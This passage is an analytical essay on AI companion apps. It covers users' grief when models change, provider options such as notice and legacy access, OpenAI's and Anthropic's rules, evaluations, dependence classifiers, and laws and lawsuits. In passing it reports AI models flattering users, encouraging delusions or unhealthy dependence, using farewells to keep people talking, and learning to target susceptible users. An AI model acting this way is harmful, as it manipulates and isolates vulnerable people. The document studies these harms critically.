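Users can worry about losing a companion before anything happens. Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff analysed 1,131 posts from a Replika forum on Reddit and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps, according to the Brazilian newspaper Tribuna do Paraná. People who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable in the relationship. They worried that the developer would change the companion's personality or close the service. This is what one would expect from Lange's argument about the provider's power to revise a companion.

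The survey also linked seeing the companion as capable of emotion to better well-being and to greater vulnerability, which was in turn linked to worse well-being. Users felt more vulnerable when the companion seemed to need them, while those who found it warm and caring reported less vulnerability and better well-being. These are all associations from one survey, so they don't establish cause. Anxious people may simply pay more attention to what the company could do.

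Defenders of user choice want users to know that a company can alter the companion, but knowing this may make the relationship less comforting. That doesn't justify keeping it from them, since users are vulnerable to such changes whether or not they feel vulnerable.

### When the old version is the harmful one

De Freitas advises companies to minimise updates that change a model's warmth or personality, but warmth may be part of what needs changing. OpenAI had already had to withdraw one version of GPT-4o for flattering users, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, steering a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. The people most attached to a model are likely to be those who have confided in it and rely on its judgement most. They may be at greatest risk from its faults and also suffer most when the company corrects those faults.

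Character.AI faced the same problem with teenagers. After a 14-year-old user died by suicide and his family sued, the company announced in October 2025 that it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

Suppose a model seriously harms 20 users a month by encouraging their delusions or self-neglect, and replacing it would cause 100 attached users serious distress, once. If the provider waited six months, the old model would harm 120 more users, and the replacement would still distress those 100, plus however many people had grown attached in the meantime. Delay makes sense here only if it reduces the distress of the change by more than the harm it allows. A real provider knows neither number well, and the two harms aren't of the same kind.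 But a faulty model continues to cause harm for as long as people use it, so a company that finds a serious fault has a strong reason to act early, before more people come to depend on it.

Safety doesn't justify every change. Half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues collected happened for reasons other than safety, and a company that withdraws a harmless companion to save money can't claim that this makes users safer.

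### What a provider can do

The easiest step a company can take is to give users notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end than when it stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. In their own comparison, lack of notice made no reliable difference to people's first reaction, but signs of depression rose faster over the following days in those who had no warning. Notice isn't enough by itself, though. Soulmate, a companion app, gave users about a week's warning before it shut down, and most of the 58 people in a study of the closure still described a painful loss, often as a kind of death. Notice also creates a safety risk, because the old model stays in use for longer. If OpenAI had given two weeks' notice before withdrawing the April 2025 update that made its model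 flatter users, hundreds of millions of people would have been exposed to it for two more weeks. A company can limit this risk by closing the old version to new users immediately.

A provider could also change the companion gradually. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest running the old and new models side by side for a while, or having the companion mention the coming change in conversation. Nobody seems to have tested either. Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues found that people saw losing a companion's facial expressions as less of a break in its identity than losing its affection, so small steps might do less damage than one large one. But Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours a day before the final ban, and the ban still distressed some of them. Gradual change also prolongs the harm, and users can't object to steps too small to notice.

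The most direct evidence supports keeping the old version available. In the imagined update, the option to go back cut mourning from 51 to 39, which was still far above the level for people whose companion hadn't changed. Offering the option when nothing had changed raised mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar option that lets workplaces and universities turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt.

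Letting users keep the old model is, however, the least safe option. Suppose that in the invented case 5% of users keep it, and that they account for 12 of the 20 serious harms each month because the most attached users are also the most at risk. The update would then prevent only eight. Keeping old versions therefore suits changes of style or cost much better than corrections of dangerous behaviour. Replika's restoration of erotic role play falls between these two kinds of change. Existing customers got the feature back and newcomers didn't, which limited the number of people exposed but didn't by itself resolve the regulator's concern about children.

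Export lets people take their conversations elsewhere. Inflection, the maker of the assistant Pi, offered this when it turned to business customers. When the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, ran out of money, it helped release OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working. Do and colleagues counted export as one of several kinds of practical help, but so few companies offered any help that the researchers couldn't tell which kind worked. Someone in a cycle of failed attempts to rescue a companion may use a complete archive to try again. People can also use export to move from a service with safeguards to one with none. Even so, the conversations are a record of the user's own life, and she has a reasonable claim to keep them whatever she does with them.

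The most ambitious proposal is to plan for an ending from the start. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists the absence of natural endpoints as a possible source of harm, since friendships fade and people move away but a companion is always there. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sketch a companion that looks like a cloud, which users would expect to disperse. When a user has made progress, for example by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the companion would suggest that the relationship could end, review what the user has practised and encourage them to write to someone they know.

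These designs are untested, and they assume there is someone to write to. In Vera's case, an AI that judged her ready to leave would be wrong and presumptuous, and the researchers doubt whether the idea respects people who prefer an AI relationship. A farewell could also strengthen the bond it is supposed to close, since companions already use goodbyes to keep people talking. Still, many participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial took the chance to say goodbye, so users might want one. But if a company is withdrawing a model because it manipulates people, the model shouldn't write its own last message. People at the company would have to write it and say that the decision to withdraw the model was theirs.

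## Can developers' rules, tests and laws protect a single relationship?

The people who would write that message also write the rules a companion follows and run the tests it has to pass before release. Legislators, regulators and courts can pressure the company too. Most of these rules, tests and laws deal with a single moment, such as a cruel reply or a missing warning, but the harm to Ines built up over six months.

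### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out rules for how the company's models should behave. The edition of 27 October 2025 had a rule headed "Respect real-world ties", which barred the model from any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI gave the rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on the model could switch it off.

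The edition illustrated the rule with good and bad replies. When a user confesses romantic feelings, the good reply is warm and tells them the feelings are fine as long as they don't withdraw from the rest of their life. The bad reply says the model feels the same and claims to understand the user in a way nobody else could. When a user is lonely one evening, the model may offer to talk but may not say it wishes it could hold them.

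OpenAI also told the model not to raise the subject of its own consciousness or make confident claims about it. An OpenAI employee, writing as reservoirsamples in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, explains that a chatbot with an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence. The company therefore aims for a default personality that is warm but doesn't try to form a bond. This default would exclude much of what made Kirk and colleagues' warmest models seem like friends.

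Another entry covered conversations that seem to conflict with the user's long-term goals. The model should briefly point out the conflict and then respect her decision, which is close to what defenders of user choice want. But OpenAI made this a guideline, its weakest level of authority, so the model may drop it if the context suggests that the user wouldn't want it.

OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes two changes that matter for companions. New guidance asks the model to use memory proportionately and to respect the user's privacy and control. For example, a model helping someone compare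 job offers may consider her past request for predictable hours, provided it states that assumption and lets her correct it. Ines's assistant would meet this standard if it mentioned the April phone call before advising her about her sister's birthday.

The other change is riskier. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that the model should adapt to each user and treat their feedback and context as evidence of what they prefer. Ines gave the app its top rating throughout the six months, so the model would have taken her feedback as a reason to carry on. OpenAI did keep a rule that the model can take a particular point of view if a user asks it to, but shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user wants to hear it.

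The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 examples on companionship have the same problem. A chatbot clearly shouldn't disparage a user's friends, but whether a tired woman should go to a dinner is much harder to judge.

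He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character. The January 2026 text accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. The standard of endorsement on reflection is the same test that Kirk and colleagues use, and it is circular in the same way.

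Dedicated companion companies can't easily adopt either approach, because characters that return affection are a large part of what they sell. Character.AI's biggest change was to restrict who can use its product.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | The model must not weaken the user's ties to other people (2025 edition) | Acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection | Users may pick or design a character as a friend or partner |
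| Claims to feelings | No confident claim either way (2025 edition) | Claude may express any emotions it has, where appropriate | Characters may claim feelings as part of their persona |
| Minors | Stricter rules for ages 13 to 17 | Adults only | No open-ended chats under 18 |

In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025), OpenAI asks its models to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and take extra care with romantic role play and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Adults can verify their age if OpenAI's age-estimating software treats them as teenagers.

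Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic's president said that Claude can never be anyone's partner, but Vera built her companion from a customised Claude.

Even a model that followed every rule would have trouble noticing the change in Ines. By June she wanted other people's company less, and the assistant may have contributed to this, so OpenAI's 2025 rule fits her situation well. But the model has to apply the rule while writing a single reply, using only the conversation and its stored notes. OpenAI's examples include a user who says she may stop talking to her friends. Ines never said anything like that, and the assistant's replies, which suggested a lunch and told her that friendships take time, resemble the ones OpenAI approves. To detect her withdrawal, the model would need an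 instruction to check its record of past conversations.

### Tests of single replies

Developers test whether a model follows their rules by grading its replies to sample conversations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's broadest set of these tests, which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 separate points in the Model Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply from 1 to 7 five times using a brief marking guide, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

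GPT-4o passed 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 84% and 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. Each point is tested with only two or three prompts on average, so a model could break a rule about real-world ties in many ways that the test would miss. The prompts also describe everyday situations without pressure or tricks, and the test doesn't yet include longer conversations.

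OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test of emotional reliance on more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be difficult. An updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. Mental health clinicians also found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI said it would test all its future models for emotional reliance before release.

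However, any two clinicians gave a reply the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time. If each had approved 70% of the replies at random, they would have agreed 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so their agreement was only moderate. The 97% therefore shows how closely the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply, which experts dispute in many cases.

In OpenAI's own example of an answer that scores well on the test, a user says she prefers talking to AIs. The model thanks her, says it wants to add to what people give her, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. That is a good answer to a hard message, though Ines's assistant gave her several similar answers.

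### Long conversations with simulated users

Because harm builds up over time, developers and researchers also test longer conversations, usually with an AI model playing the user. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a newer company figure from an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, recent models followed the safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model.

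That is a large improvement, but the percentages are per response, not per conversation. If failures were independent, a model that fails in 1% of responses would fail at least once in about 40% of 50-response conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Failures would be rarer in real conversations, since the test is harder than ordinary use.

Outside researchers have found progress too. According to Digital Trends, the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, was less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence or reinforce possible delusions. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o. Other outside tests, including Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy test and the goodbye audit of companion apps, have been less reassuring.

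Most of these tests still cover a single conversation. A team at Carnegie Mellon University wants to simulate how a relationship develops, as Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*. The researchers plan to give simulated users different characteristics and see which AI behaviours lead to unhealthy attachment. Hong Shen, one of the team, says they are "trying to find the right moment to intervene". Developers could eventually use such simulations to test AI companions before release without putting real people at risk.

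Simulation can show whether a companion's conduct gets worse after weeks of messages, for example whether it starts to discourage the user from seeing friends. It is much weaker evidence of how the user is affected. An AI playing the user can write that it misses the companion, but it cannot lose sleep or drift away from its family. It would show attachment in whatever way its training text suggests people do. Researchers would need to check simulated attachment against real people followed for months, and such studies are scarce.

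### Classifiers on real conversations

A company can also use software to analyze its users' actual conversations. OpenAI did this to look for signs of emotional reliance, which it defines as potential exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, the more than 900 million weekly users that Digital Trends reports for October 2026 would include about 1.35 million people showing such attachment.

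The company also estimated that its update had cut unsuitable replies in such conversations by about 80%. Search Engine Journal points out that these figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations and its clinicians' reviews, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change a good deal as it refines its definitions. The rate also covers only what people reveal in their messages. Ines's colleagues had noticed by spring that she no longer came to dinner, but a classifier would have found little in her chats before the fifth month, when she wrote that nobody else understood her.

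Like users in crisis, people who show this sign are rare, which makes them hard to detect accurately. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of the users who show the sign and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. This is how it would do among a million weekly users at OpenAI's rate:

| | Show the sign | Don't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
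| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%, because people without the sign outnumber those with it by 666 to one. For half its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 people without the sign. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

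A detector like the one in the example would flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI's method must therefore make far fewer false alarms or correct for them, and a small error in that correction would change the published rate a lot.

Waiting for a second flag would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem. If the detector's mistakes were independent from week to week, it would flag only about 100 people without the sign two weeks running, along with 1,215 of those who have it, and 92% of the double flags would be right. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because someone who writes affectionately to everyone, or is drafting a romance novel, will look attached every week. If 30% of the wrongly flagged people were flagged again, only 29% of the double flags would be right.

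### A detector built for overreliance

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to define more precisely what such a detector should look for. They listed 14 behaviours associated with emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. They listed 35 kinds of harm separately, such as isolation or lost confidence, which lets researchers check how often the behaviours come with harm. Five of them applied both lists, turn by turn, to 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, leaving out pure role play.

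At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and 10.5% showed a visible harm linked to the AI. The 63.2% doesn't mean that most of these people were overreliant. The behaviour that appeared in the most conversations was treating the companion as a genuine social partner, as when one user asked it for stories about its life as a spy. The one that occurred most often was talking about one's private life, which people also do with friends. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviours, and five conversations accounted for 61% of those messages.

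Next, the researchers had three openly available AI models look for each behaviour, with up to five messages on either side for context. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup met the study's own standard for satisfactory performance. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of about two dozen setups for each behaviour using the same conversations they used for scoring.

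They also tested on a mixture in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and warn that accuracy in real use would be lower. Messages showing emotional dependence made up 1.4% of users' messages in the study. The best setup for detecting them scored 0.784 on a measure that combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. If both shares were 78.4%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the other test messages. Among 1,000 messages at the 1.4% rate, it would catch 11 of the 14 real cases and raise 53 false alarms, so about one flag in six would be right. Real use might produce slightly fewer false alarms, because half of the other test messages were deliberately hard ones. A general assistant, whose users mostly want help with tasks, would have fewer real cases, so a smaller share of its flags would be right.

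No setup detected users saying that they don't need to talk to other people, or compulsively returning to the companion. These two behaviours come closest to what emotional dependence means, and they were also the rarest, with five examples of the first and one of the second. People seldom write such things down. The detector for exclusivity, the claim that only the AI can meet the user's needs, might have worked better for Ines, who wrote something close to that in May. That would have been a month before the invitations stopped altogether, but after she had turned down most of them.

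Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, half had conversation histories of only a few hours, although the average was 92 days. Nguyen and colleagues found that harm depended on a combination of behaviours, such as deference to the AI along with distress and little other support, and not on any single one. They suggest that companies respond in stages as such patterns recur, rather than to isolated signs.

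### What the law requires

Most laws on AI companions so far deal with crises, children and disclosure. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) describes California's SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025, as one of the first attempts to regulate companions specifically. The law requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide, to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and to give minors regular reminders. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets people injured by a violation sue for damages.

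New York's law came into force slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. Companies must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) that they aren't talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

The European Union has no law written for AI companions. The Bennett School article, an opinion piece, argues that gaps in the EU's AI Act leave them partly unregulated. The Act's provisions on emotion recognition cover only biometric data such as faces and voices, not software that infers a mood from someone's messages. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The article finds similar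 gaps in Britain, where the Online Safety Act covers companions when they let users share content but concentrates on removing harmful material and protecting children.

China's July 2026 rules go furthest, because they forbid companies to induce emotional dependence.

| Law | Main duty | What it would have done for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicide protocol, disclosure, reminders for minors | Told her what she already knew |
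| New York | Suicide protocol, regular disclosure | Shown her a notice each day |
| EU, AI Act | No harmful manipulation, disclosure | Little, as the assistant didn't manipulate her |
| China, 2026 rules | No inducing of emotional dependence | Possibly applied, if anyone could show what caused her dependence |

The first two rows assume that the laws cover a general assistant, which lawyers could dispute. Reminders are also a weak protection in any app. Ines chats for two or three hours in an evening, so New York's three-hour notice would rarely appear, and if it did, it would tell her that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows. The Bennett School article quotes a Reddit user with an AI companion who wrote, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

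China's approach addresses the harm itself, but it is hard to comply with when nobody can measure how much of a user's dependence comes from the design. A law that forbids an outcome without providing a test for it gives cautious companies a reason to withdraw features, as some did in China, whether or not they were harmful.

Legislators can also restrict a whole group's access to companions. A California bill, AB 1064, would have done this for minors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI by preventing them from using it. At the federal level, the Bennett School article judged comprehensive regulation unlikely under an administration that puts competitiveness first. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, did order seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companions for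 harm to children. Such an order gives the agency information but doesn't change any product.

### Fines and lawsuits

Italy imposed the clearest penalty against a companion provider so far, a €5 million fine on Replika's owner, under a general privacy law. That law suited the case because the regulator could check for age controls and a legal basis for using people's data without judging anyone's relationship. But the fine came about two years after Italy's first order, which immediately led to a change to Replika that left many users mourning.

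Lawsuits deal more directly with individual relationships. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, treated it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his life offline. She also sued Google. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the companion had contributed to his death. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over harm they attributed to GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. The same report links long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides but cautions that such associations don't establish cause.

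A court can compare the full transcript with testimony from parents, friends and teachers, which tests and regulators mostly can't do. This lets it examine both the conversations and the person's life outside them. Lindahl reports that the Carnegie Mellon team is studying court documents for this reason, since chats are private and researchers have few other ways to learn how a relationship turned harmful.

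But lawsuits come after the harm, and usually only after the worst harm. Court files also leave out the many intense relationships that never led to a case, so researchers can't use them to learn which warning signs are reliable. Ines would have no case. Although she could show that she sees less of her sister, she couldn't point to a reply that broke a duty, and the company could use her own ratings as evidence. A broad duty of care or loyalty, which some legal scholars propose, would give her grounds to sue, though she would still have to prove that the assistant caused the change.

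The Bennett School article proposes holding companies to the standards that apply to people who do the same work. An AI that offers therapy would need the oversight that therapists have, and one that forms emotional bonds with children would owe them a caregiver's duty of care. This works best where a profession already has standards. Friendship has no licensing, so a human friend who listened to Ines every night until midnight would have broken no rule either.

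### What protection for one relationship would need

Protecting someone like Ines requires information about her life over several months, and the company has only part of it. With her consent, an assistant could ask every month how often she had seen other people, how she was sleeping and whether she was using it more than she wanted to. The company could then compare answers across versions of its model to find changes that ratings of single replies can't show. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to working for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help them. Monthly answers would let OpenAI, or anyone checking on it, find out whether it is keeping that commitment.

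A user such as Ines could also control the software herself. Besides enforcing the limits she sets, it could count her late nights and her mentions of other people, and show the result only to her. It could run on her own computer, as Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own machines to keep the donated chats away from outside companies. Frequent errors are acceptable here, because a mistaken note that she has mentioned her sister less this month would take only a few seconds of her time. But she might ignore the summary. She could ask in January for a friend to receive it too, which would protect her better but give her less privacy.

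Outsiders also need data to check the companies' figures. Some users donate their chats, but they are a selective group. Of the 303 Replika and Character.AI users in the survey that Nguyen and colleagues drew on, 167 agreed to share their chats and 130 supplied usable ones. People with the most painful or embarrassing histories may be the least willing to share them. Regulators could instead require companies to let approved researchers run their own classifiers inside the companies' systems and take away only totals. The researchers could then check a figure like OpenAI's 0.15% without any transcripts leaving the company.

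All of these measures reduce privacy, and monitoring by the company reduces it most. At OpenAI's rate, software has to scan about 740 people's conversations to find one person who shows signs of heightened attachment. If staff then reviewed every flag from the detector in the table, for every million users they would read the private messages of nearly 10,000 people who showed no such signs. Some of those people would be confiding things they had told nobody else. If users knew that staff might read their messages, those who most needed to talk might say less or move to an app that doesn't monitor conversations.

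The flags are also valuable to the company because they identify its most attached users, who are the least likely to leave and perhaps the most willing to pay. Williams and colleagues showed in experiments that training on feedback can lead a model to pick out susceptible users even when nobody intends it, and a reliable label would make that easier. If companies monitor for dependence, regulators would need to set a date for deleting the results and keep them away from the teams that set prices, sell advertising and train models on users' ratings.
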